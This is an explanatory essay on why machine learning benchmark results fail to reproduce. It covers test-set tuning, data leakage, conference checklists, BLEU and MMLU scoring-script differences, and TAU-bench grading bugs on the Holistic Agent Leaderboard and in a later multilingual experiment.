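Some papers also used the test data for tuning. Researchers normally divide a dataset into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. The NCF code chose the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, based on the test results. The code for another method, MCRec, did this separately for each measure, so the scores in its results table may come from different versions of the model. Tuning on test data raises scores even if nobody intends it, as does reporting the best policy found during Atari training.

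The strangest case was SpectralCF, whose recall (the share of relevant items it found) was 50% higher than the best baseline's when its developers' published split of the MovieLens data into training and test sets was used. But the most popular items were far more dominant in that test set than they would be in a random split. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made new random splits, following the paper's description. SpectralCF's top 20 recommendations then included 18.4% of the relevant items, compared with 18.5% for the popularity list and 29.1% for the best baseline. They asked SpectralCF's developers about the published split and received no explanation.

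Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found similar problems in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. A classic method is the triplet loss. It compares an image with one of the same class, at distance *d*_same, and one of a different class, at distance *d*_diff, and minimizes

max(0, *d*_same − *d*_diff + *m*)

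where the margin *m* is how much farther away the different image should be. The contrastive loss, which is equally old, works with pairs of images. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled its accuracy.

Some of the low baseline scores in these papers seem to come from a 2016 paper that implemented both losses poorly. It used only *N*/2 pairs from a batch of *N* images, which is 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. It also set *m* to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers copied the numbers instead of running the baselines themselves. Some also gave their own method a better network. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on a dataset of bird photos, compared with 41.1% for the GoogleNet that competing methods used. Most papers had no validation set and reported the best test score from training.

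Musgrave and colleagues compared 14 methods on the same network, chose the settings without using the test data, and trained each method ten times. The table shows how often the nearest image belonged to the right class for five of the methods.

| Method | Year | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
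| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7% | 83.6% | 75.9% |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3% | 84.5% | 76.1% |

On the bird photos, the contrastive loss from 2006 scored highest of all 14 methods. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend over the years as relatively flat. This slightly understates the newer methods' gains. The best of them beat the contrastive loss by 3 to 4 points on cars and products, which is well outside the confidence intervals but very far from a doubling. Using one setup for every method can also disadvantage some of them. FastAP, for example, did much better on the bird photos with larger batches.

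### Data leakage

Tuning on the test set is one form of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches a model. Leakage has caused many errors in sciences that have adopted machine learning.

In political science, several papers reported that complex models such as random forests predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Data on countries have gaps, such as a missing figure for economic output, and researchers often fill them with estimates based on the rest of the table. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in the training and test data together. This can leak information between the two, in which case the test no longer measures how well a model predicts wars in unseen data. Two other papers wrongly reused a dataset with filled gaps, and a fourth gave the model variables that stood in for the outcome. When Sayash Kapoor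 and Arvind Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers. They add that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. In May 2024, their project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, raised the count to 648 papers in 30 fields. The count does not show how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. The share of flawed papers also varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one on brain imaging to 156 of 171 in one on predicting court decisions. The review on court decisions accounts for almost a quarter of the 648 papers.

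### The NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility program

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, responded to the general concern in 2019 with three measures, which Pineau and colleagues describe.

The first was a code policy, under which the conference expected, but did not require, accepted papers with a new algorithm to include code by the deadline for the final version. The share of papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The policy probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because code release was already becoming more common, and ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in 2019 by encouraging it.

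The second was a checklist on which every author had to state, among other things, whether the paper described how the experiments were run and clearly defined its error bars. For 87% of submissions, authors claimed to define their measures and statistics clearly, yet for 36% they answered that error bars did not apply. About a third of reviewers found the checklist useful for judging a paper.

The third was a challenge in which volunteers, many of them students on a course, tried to reproduce accepted papers. Participants from 73 institutions claimed 173 papers, and the organizers sent 84 reports through review. Pineau and colleagues decided not to give a single reproducibility score because most reports were too nuanced. They said they had no conclusive evidence that the program had improved the quality of papers.

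AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, introduced their own checklists in 2021, and ICML did so in 2023. ICLR chose a voluntary statement instead. NeurIPS now rejects papers without review if they lack a checklist, and it publishes the answers with each paper, according to the instructions reprinted in *Lost in the Request* (2026). Authors may still answer "no" with a short justification.

Releasing code remains voluntary at these conferences. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to check the code links of papers from five conferences between 2021 and 2025. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with usable training code rose from 37% in 2021 to 47% in 2024, then fell to 36% in 2025. The share also fell at the other four conferences, though only by about a point at ICML. Some of the drop may be temporary, since researchers have had less time to release code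 for recent papers.

These shares are much lower than the 74.4% of 2019, mainly because they measure something else. The language model found an apparent code link in 86% of NeurIPS 2024 papers, but only 51% led to a repository with training or test code. Some links were dead, some led to other people's tools, and some repositories held little more than a short description. A search for links also misses code that authors uploaded as a file.

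### Did the reforms make results more repeatable?

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) tested the checklists most directly, in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used language models to check 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 for seven kinds of information, such as code, data and hardware. At each of five conferences, they compared how quickly the reporting of each kind improved per year before and after the conference introduced its checklist or statement. If the checklists had worked, most of these 35 trends should have become steeper. Only 15 did, which is no better than chance (*p* = 0.84).

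Hardware was an exception, because the share of NeurIPS papers that described it had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year and then rose by 11.7. For most other items, the improvement had begun earlier. The checklists may still have helped, because the older trends might have slowed without them, and reporting of an item can't rise much further when nearly every paper already includes it. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, examined 10,405 checklist responses from language-processing conferences and found more reporting of hyperparameters and summary statistics after the checklist arrived. Neither team re-ran experiments, so both studies cover only what papers report.

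The case for shared code is stronger, though it rests on small samples. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, selected 30 highly cited studies and tried to reproduce 22, spending at most 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced 6 of the 7 studies that shared code and data (86%), but only 5 of the 15 that shared data alone (33%). Fisher's exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.06 for this difference. Most of the attempts without code ended because time ran out, so some might have succeeded with more work.

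Coakley and colleagues used these two percentages to estimate that the reproducible share of AI papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. For 2024 the calculation is roughly

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

where 64% of papers mention open code and data, and 27% only open data. The estimate assumes that results from 22 older studies hold for tens of thousands of papers. It also treats any mention of a code link as shared code, and many such links lead nowhere. The direction of the trend is plausible, but I would put little weight on the 64%.

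Other evidence suggests that access to code helps but does not guarantee that a paper can be reproduced. *CORE-Bench* (2024) found that 10 of the 28 reports on papers with complete code and data in the 2022 reproducibility challenge reproduced the paper only partially. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest AI agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% of those without trained models, and 12% of those without code. These rates depend on the agent's ability as well as on the papers.

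### Why published code does not settle a dispute

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 68%, and a second team runs the published code and gets 62%. The second team may have had an unlucky seed or a newer version of a software library. The original team may have picked the best of several training attempts or left difficult examples out of the test, both of which Hicsonmez and colleagues list as known bad practices. The published code is compatible with all of these explanations. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that, for software releases in general, outsiders can't confirm that the published code is the code that ran.

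Disputes about which method is better are even harder to settle, because they also depend on the baselines. In *We share our code online*, Shehzad, Breuer and colleagues (2025) argue that sharing only the new model's code is usually not enough. Checklists don't solve this problem, because they record what authors say they did. The NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", according to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026).

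If the original team had kept the model's answers, anyone could re-grade them. A result of 68% would show that the team had calculated its number correctly, and the remaining question would be how the model produced those answers. A result of 62% would point to a scoring or reporting error. Saved answers can be forged, but they help locate the source of an honest disagreement. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could explain SpectralCF's high score only because the SpectralCF team had published its test data, which did not match the random split described in the paper.

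## BLEU and MMLU: one output, several scoring scripts

Two scripts can give the same saved output different scores even if neither has a bug. Machine translation provides a well-documented case. Researchers in this field have long compared systems by BLEU, which measures how much a system's translation overlaps with a human one, the reference. BLEU takes the share of the system's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the reference (*p*₁ to *p*₄). It then combines the four shares and applies a penalty, BP, if the translation is too short:

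BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

The formula doesn't define what counts as a word. That depends on tokenization, which splits text into units and may treat "rich-text" as one word or two. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) tested how much this matters, using one system's translations from a 2017 competition in twelve language directions. Post scored the same translations repeatedly with different preprocessing. The table shows the results for three of the directions.

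| Preprocessing | German to English | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tokenizer, run by the researcher | 31.2 | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| The same, with compounds split | 31.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| The competition's official script | 33.0 | 26.6 | 32.0 |

The largest gap was 1.8 points, for German to English, and the average over all twelve directions was about 1.0. Many papers claimed smaller improvements. No fixed correction converts one kind of score into another, because the official script gives the highest score for German to English but the lowest for English to Russian. Ignoring capitalization adds another 1.2 points to the official German-to-English score, so two papers could report 31.2 and 34.2 for identical translations.

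BLEU scores also depend on the number of reference translations and the version of the test set. A system translating from English to Finnish scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two. The popular English-German test set from 2014 exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers didn't say which one they used. Post couldn't determine the preprocessing behind four of seven influential papers, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

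Post's answer was a program called sacreBLEU. It downloads the reference translations itself, so researchers cannot alter them, and it applies the official tokenization. It also prints a short string to copy into the paper. The string records the test set, the number of references, how capital letters and zero counts were treated, and the program version. For example, `tok.13a` means the official tokenizer was used. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes sacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores.

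### Three ways to read a multiple-choice answer

Multiple-choice tests seem to avoid these problems, since each question has one correct option. But a script still has to work out which option the model chose. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used test of this kind, with four options per question and 57 subjects. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a script can turn these probabilities into an answer in three main ways:

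1. It can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and take the highest.
2. It can compare the probabilities of the whole answers. For each option, it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, each given the ones before it. (In practice it adds their logarithms.)
3. It can let the model write a response and search the text for a letter.

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the correct option is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4". Suppose a weak model gives the following invented probabilities.

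| Option | Letter | Rest of the answer, given the letter | Whole answer | Tokens | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 10 | 0.69 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 8 | 0.61 |
| C | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 6 | 0.65 |
| D | 5% | 20% | 1.0% | 10 | 0.63 |

Comparing the letters' probabilities gives A, the correct answer. Comparing whole answers gives C, partly because "via hexokinase" is short and each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. Some scripts correct for length by averaging over tokens, and here a geometric mean gives A again. Suppose the most likely next token is "Glucose", at 30%. If the model writes its own response, it begins "Glucose enters the cell…", and a script that requires a letter gives it no credit.

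### The 2023 leaderboard dispute

In 2023, this kind of difference caused confusion about LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its scores came from lm-eval, a free evaluation library by the research group EleutherAI. Users noticed that LLaMA's MMLU score on the leaderboard was far below the one in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company then ran several models through three scripts. The original script, by MMLU's developers at Berkeley, compared letters. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, checked the letter that the model generated. The January 2023 version of lm-eval compared whole answers.

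| Model | HELM | Original script | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B's score differed by 14.9 points between HELM and lm-eval. The ranking also changed: Falcon-40B came first of these five models under lm-eval and third under the other two scripts. The weakest models scored higher under lm-eval than under the other two scripts, where they were close to the 25% expected from guessing. They may have been able to identify some correct answers but not match them to letters.

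The table doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, because the prompts also differed slightly. For example, only lm-eval left out the line that named the subject. A bug may also have affected the scores. In the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that lm-eval had tokenized text incorrectly for LLaMA and that a later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average. It is unclear how much of the 14.9 points this explains. Contributors to lm-eval soon changed its MMLU scoring to match the original script, and Hugging Face updated the leaderboard.

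### Prompt templates

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison by keeping MMLU's prompt, with its lettered options, and changing only whether lm-eval compared the letters or the texts of the answers. Mistral-7B scored 58.6% by letters and 48.3% by texts, while Falcon-7B scored 25.4% and 29.1%. As in 2023, comparing answer texts lowered a strong model's score and raised a weak one's.

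The effect was larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the two setups also differed in the prompt. The "cloze" template shows only the question, and the script compares the probabilities of the answer texts. The MMLU-style template also lists the options, and the script compares the probabilities of their letters.

| Model | Cloze | MMLU-style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
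| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mixtral scores 24.6 points higher on ARC with the MMLU-style template than with the cloze template. (Masters and colleagues include this difference in their catalogue of 37 scoring discrepancies but wrongly attribute it to MMLU.) The MMLU-style template arguably sets an easier task for a capable model, which can compare the options and rule some out. Mixtral beats Mistral-7B with either template, but Mistral-7B's MMLU-style score is 15.7 points above Mixtral's cloze score. A reader who compared those two scores would wrongly rank Mistral-7B higher, and the confidence intervals of 2 to 3 points wouldn't reveal the mistake. The paper that introduced Mixtral didn't describe its evaluation setup. Biderman and colleagues got results consistent with the paper's ARC score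 using the MMLU-style template, but not with the cloze template.

Naming the scoring method isn't enough to predict its effect. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, also tested Mistral-7B on MMLU without example questions, but with differently worded prompts. The model got 38.5% when scored by letters and 59.7% when scored by whole answers, so whole-answer scoring raised the result here, though it had lowered it for Biderman and colleagues.

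Two scoring methods can also give similar totals but different answers. For LLaMA-2-70B-chat, Lyu and colleagues got 56.6% by letters and 55.5% from generated text, but the two methods gave different options on 15.5% of the questions.

### How current tools differ

These gaps are now historical, because the models are obsolete and lm-eval has changed its default scoring. Current tools differ mainly in whether they score the text the model generates.

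Letter probabilities are a poor guide to what chat models write, because these models often begin with a phrase such as "The correct answer is" rather than the letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the most probable letter for Llama2-7b-Chat differed from its written answer on 51.4% of MMLU questions. Accuracy differed much less, at 34.9% by letter probability and 41.0% by text, because both answers were wrong in many of these conflicts. The size of the problem depends heavily on the model. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports scores of 30.2% by letter probability and 50.8% by text for Gemma-7b-Inst, but 53.2% and 53.6% for a Mistral chat model.

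Masters and colleagues compared the April 2026 versions of three public tools. For MMLU, lm-eval compares letter probabilities, although it offers more than a dozen variants of the test. OpenAI's simple-evals searches generated text for a letter. Hugging Face's lighteval looks for an exact match with the correct option's label. The tools can also differ when a prompt is too long for the model. Both lm-eval and lighteval cut off the beginning of the prompt and score the answer as usual, without reporting how many questions this affected.

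Scripts that read text usually find the answer with a regular expression, a search pattern for text. The script for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, first looks for phrases like "answer is (C)". If it finds none, according to *ABCD* (2026), it takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. This could be the pronoun in "so I am not sure", which the script would read as option I. Other evaluators use a second language model to find the answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) runs five search patterns first, but takes the final answer from a small OpenAI model whenever that model returns one.

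The choice of extraction rule can greatly change the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) applied three rules to the same saved responses from Qwen3-8B to 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that matched certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, presumably because it often picked up intermediate results.

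A scoring rule can't extract an answer from a response that was cut off before the model gave one. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2% of the model's responses were cut off, and it scored 51.55%. It scored 93.18% when the limit was 1,024 tokens.

### A hedging answer on GPQA

Masters and colleagues describe how the three tools would handle a hedging answer on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Suppose the correct option is C and a model writes, "Both B and C are plausible. C fits the data slightly better, but I can't be certain."

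- simple-evals searches for a phrase such as "Answer: C" and finds none. It records a zero and keeps the question in the denominator.
- lm-eval, in its standard GPQA tasks, never asks the model to write anything. It compares the probabilities of the options, so a model that leans toward C will probably get the point.
- lighteval gives a zero, according to Masters and colleagues. The code they cite does this for empty responses, such as those left by a content filter, so it is less clear what happens to a hedge.

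Masters and colleagues conclude that the tools produce three different accuracies, but by their own description two of the tools score this answer zero. lm-eval also doesn't grade the same output, because it doesn't use the text. The choice of tool could still easily matter. If a model hedges on 10 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond and leans toward the correct option on 6 of them, its score could differ by 3 points between simple-evals and lm-eval.

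### When the script hardly matters

When Masters and colleagues re-graded saved GPQA outputs with different extraction rules, the score changed by only 1.0 percentage point. For HumanEval, where a model writes short Python functions and the grader runs them against tests, different grading programs changed the score by 0.6 points. These differences are small enough to ignore in most comparisons, but not between two models a point apart.

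The small GPQA result is compatible with the hedging example. Re-grading saved text can compare only rules that work on text, so it can't reveal the score that letter probabilities would have produced. And if nearly every response states its answer clearly, any sensible rule will extract it.

A bad extraction rule can change scores a lot even on a simple test. GSM8K asks for a single number, yet scores under Verma's three rules differed by 35.8 points. That is more than any gap in the re-grading experiments by Masters and colleagues, who argue that these effects grow with the complexity of the evaluation because their largest gaps come from agent tasks.

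### Is one of the scripts correct?

Some scripts are simply wrong. For example, a script might reject 0.5 when the reference answer is ½, or treat a number from the middle of a calculation as the model's final answer.

In other cases, the scripts measure different things. Letter probabilities show which option a model gives the highest probability. This is useful for base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions and may not answer in a usable form. Generated text is closer to what a user would see. A strict format rule also tests whether the model follows instructions, which matters if another program has to read the answer. Scoring the hedging answer as zero is defensible if the aim is to test whether the model commits to an answer, but not if the aim is to measure knowledge.

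The two can be hard to tell apart. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that a script failed to find an answer in 97.99% of the Korean responses from Gemma-3-4B-It, a small Google model, but in only 13.33% of its English ones. The paper counts such failures as wrong answers because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in that language. With better extraction, the failure rate fell below 15% for every model. So most of the Korean responses must have contained an answer that the first script missed, and a score based on that script would have greatly understated what the model knew.

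One way to investigate a gap is to change one step at a time, as *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) does in its audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. It scores the original responses with the original rule, then with a fixed search pattern. Next, it applies the same pattern to responses from a standardized prompt, and finally it has a model judge those responses.

Agreeing on one script would make scores comparable. This has worked in sentence parsing, where, Post notes, researchers used the same scoring program for almost thirty years. But a shared script can be a bad fit for some data. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "GERN1\*". sacreBLEU's default tokenizer splits off the asterisks, which then count as matching words. One sentence scores 25.61 this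 way and 10.18 with tokenization turned off.

Many language-model benchmarks also have no obvious standard to adopt. ARC, for example, is older than the practice of testing models with prompts, so its creators never specified a prompt. The developers of lm-eval follow the paper that introduced a benchmark where they can, and otherwise the first paper that turned it into prompts. In 2024, Stanford standardized the prompts for MMLU and published every prompt and prediction, partly because companies had been reporting scores from non-standard prompts (Stanford CRFM, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, 2024). A shared scoring rule based on probabilities would also exclude the many commercial models whose providers don't reveal those probabilities.

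A common script doesn't guarantee a correct score, either. The 2023 leaderboard ran every model through the same version of lm-eval and still ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B until the script changed. For this reason, lm-eval now reports a version number for each task, which goes up whenever a change affects scoring.

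## TAU-bench: when the grader runs and what it leaves behind

TAU-bench (τ-bench), introduced by Yao and colleagues in 2024, tests agents on customer service tasks for an airline and an online shop. It grades what the agents do as well as what they write. The agent talks to a customer, played by a second language model, and uses tools to search and change a database of flights, bookings and customers. The agent has to follow a written policy that covers, for example, which bookings it may cancel.

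### How the benchmark computes its reward

Each task contains a customer profile, instructions for the simulated customer and a list of reference actions, as *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes. The reference actions are the tool calls of a correct solution. Suppose a customer wants to add a suitcase to a booking. The reference actions might look up the booking and then raise its number of bags from one to two. TAU-bench grades the agent's attempt in five steps:

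1. The episode ends. Either the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.
2. The grader computes a hash of the database, which is a short code that changes if any entry changes.
3. It resets the database to its original state and carries out the reference actions.
4. It computes a second hash and compares the two. They match if the agent added one bag to the right booking and changed nothing else.
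5. It checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task requires, such as a price.

The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The agent can look up the booking three times or ask its questions in an unusual order without affecting the reward, because only the final database state and the required facts count.

The grader runs only when the episode formally ends, and it never restores the agent's version of the database. Both details later led to wrong scores.

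### What the database check can miss

Some tasks require no change to the database. If the policy forbids a cancellation, for example, the agent should refuse and leave the booking alone. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state. According to the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, a do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%).

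A grader could instead compare the agent's tool calls with the reference actions, either in order or as an unordered set. Masters and colleagues applied both approaches to the same saved TAU-bench rollouts. The choice of grader changed scores by 16.9 percentage points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Comparing actions would catch the do-nothing agent whenever the reference solution includes a lookup. But it could also fail an agent that found the right flight through a different search. The database check is closer to what an airline cares about, at least for tasks that change a booking. For tasks that only require information, it provides very little evidence of whether the agent helped the customer.

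*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) shows that the check of the agent's messages counts a required number as present even if it appears only inside a longer number. If the correct refund is $350, a reply that promises $3500 can pass.

The reference actions can be wrong too. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking by a team based at Princeton University, has a warning on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or description. A second page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers the other 26. In some of the excluded tasks, the reference actions cancel flights that the policy forbids the agent to cancel, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Others refer to dates in the past, which makes the requested change impossible.

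### Ungraded episodes on HAL

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, an attempt to make agent scores more comparable by running nine benchmarks through a shared harness. The team ran 21,730 rollouts of nine models for about $40,000 and published the logs. Two team members, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had earlier compiled the list of papers affected by data leakage.

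The team found a leak in its own TAU-bench runs when it analyzed the logs, after it had paid for the runs. A scaffold called Few Shot had test tasks among its worked examples. The team removed that scaffold's results in December 2025, according to HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*.

The two remaining scaffolds were Tool-Calling, which was written for TAU-bench, and the Generalist, which is meant to work on many benchmarks. The results page shows large gaps between them. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, scored 56% with Tool-Calling and 18% with the Generalist. These gaps make a general-purpose scaffold look much worse at this job.

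Liu traced most of the difference to how the Generalist ends conversations. When it finishes its work, it sends the customer one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal, so the episode never formally ends, the grader never runs, and HAL stores a reward of zero. The grader does run if the Generalist has transferred the customer to a human, because the transfer tool itself ends the episode.

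As a result, the grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded episodes ended with a message to the customer after a median of nine actions, far below any limit, so the agent had not run out of steps.

To re-grade the saved rollouts, Liu replayed the agent's tool calls in the same version of TAU-bench and applied the benchmark's own reward function. On the 41 tasks whose reference actions query or change the database, the Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, averaged over all its runs with ten models. Nine of the models had also run with Tool-Calling, which led the Generalist by 13 points before re-grading and tied with it afterward.

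| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

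The Tool-Calling column also shows re-graded scores, but re-grading changed them by at most 2.5 points. The tie is only in the average, because the Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, though by 3 points or less with five of them now. Its large leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash offset those deficits.

### How much of the gain was real work

Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference actions only read the database. On these tasks, an agent generally passes the database check if it changes nothing, so many of the new passes don't show that the agent helped the customer.

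Tasks that require a database change are better evidence. On these, the Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33% because 23 ungraded episodes passed once graded. In all 23, the agent had made the required change itself, but HAL had recorded a failure. Liu's scores and record counts imply about 77 new passes in total, so roughly 70% of the gain came from read-only tasks.

Tool-Calling had always received the same easy credit, so the credit doesn't make the re-graded comparison unfair, but it does make the absolute scores hard to interpret. Of the 26 results on HAL's page, 13 are below 38%, so a do-nothing agent whose episodes were all graded would have beaten half of them. Some of those low scores come from missing grades.

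The scaffolds also differ in ways that re-grading can't remove. Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the model's instructions, whereas the Generalist has to open a file to read it, and the two have different step limits. The tie removes the evidence that the Generalist was far behind, but because of these differences it doesn't show that specialized design has no value.

Liu checked the method on episodes that already had a grade. The offline result matched the recorded grade for 97% of the Tool-Calling episodes but only 84% of the Generalist ones. In nearly all of the disagreements, HAL had passed the episode and the offline method failed it, so the corrected Generalist score is more likely to be too low than too high. Liu also revised an earlier count, published in September 2026, because it had missed 73 Generalist episodes in which the grader did run.

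### Reference actions and doubled costs in the records

TAU-bench keeps a list of every action taken in its environment. The grader runs the reference actions through the same function the agent uses, so those actions also go onto the list. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions.

Liu found such additions in 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records. In 58 records the agent made no tool calls, yet the record contains the complete reference solution. A developer who trained a new model on these records would partly be training it on the reference solutions, and a researcher who counted the agent's actions would get the wrong number.

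Replaying the recorded actions reproduced the recorded reward in only 70% of the records Liu tested, but this rose to 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. Cutting off the end of each record isn't enough to remove them, because after a transfer to a human colleague, HAL adds the Generalist's closing message, which leaves the grader's actions in the middle of the record.

The cost column had an unrelated error. With some combinations of scaffold and provider, HAL's logging software records each model request twice, once for a general-purpose wrapper and once for the provider's own software inside it. Both entries contain the same token counts, and HAL added them together. In 70 of the 134 runs that Liu examined, the reported usage was exactly twice the true figure, and in 46 it was correct.

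Because the doubling was uneven, the listed costs don't allow a reliable comparison between agents. HAL lists a Tool-Calling run with Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, although the run cost $74.99. A correctly counted run costing $100 would look cheaper than this one, even though it was more expensive. HAL's team had removed duplicate entries when preparing the logs for its own analysis of agent behavior, but the cost calculation still included them.

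### Chen's second reading of the database

The grader's failure to restore the database had a larger effect in an experiment by Chen, which tested whether the results depend on the customer's language. Four agents attempted 30 of the online-shop tasks, with customers who wrote in English or Chinese. Six models played the customer, and Chen ran each combination three times, for 4,320 episodes in total.

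TAU-bench's own runner gives the correct database result here. It hashes the agent's database before the reset, returns the reward and doesn't use the database again. Chen's harness, a separate program, scored each episode again after it had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the grader compared the reference solution with itself and found a match. In a minimal test, even an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check.

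The fault therefore came from combining the two programs. TAU-bench's function has a side effect that is harmless in its own runner, but Chen's harness relied on the database staying as the agent had left it. Others, including Liu, had already reported the side effect publicly, and Chen measured how much damage it can do.

The mechanism affected all but 137 episodes, which reached the step limit and so never had a first grading. In the other 4,183, it guaranteed a pass on the database check. The harness recorded 4,194 database passes, so almost all of them were automatic.

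Chen couldn't repeat the episodes because the provider offers neither fixed model versions nor a working random seed. Instead, Chen replayed each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean copy of the database and graded the result. All 33,402 tool responses were identical to the originals, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. The 137 unaffected episodes also kept their original database results.

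Database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. In total, 1,244 episodes changed from success to failure and none changed the other way.

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 points |
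| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 points |

The error hid real differences between agents because it passed careful and careless ones alike. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third after the correction. Its original lead of 0.3 points was too small to be meaningful, but it now trails Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6). The data don't show whether Qwen3.7-Plus or Qwen3.8-Max is better. The corrected scores may still be slightly too high because Chen kept the lenient rule for matching numbers.

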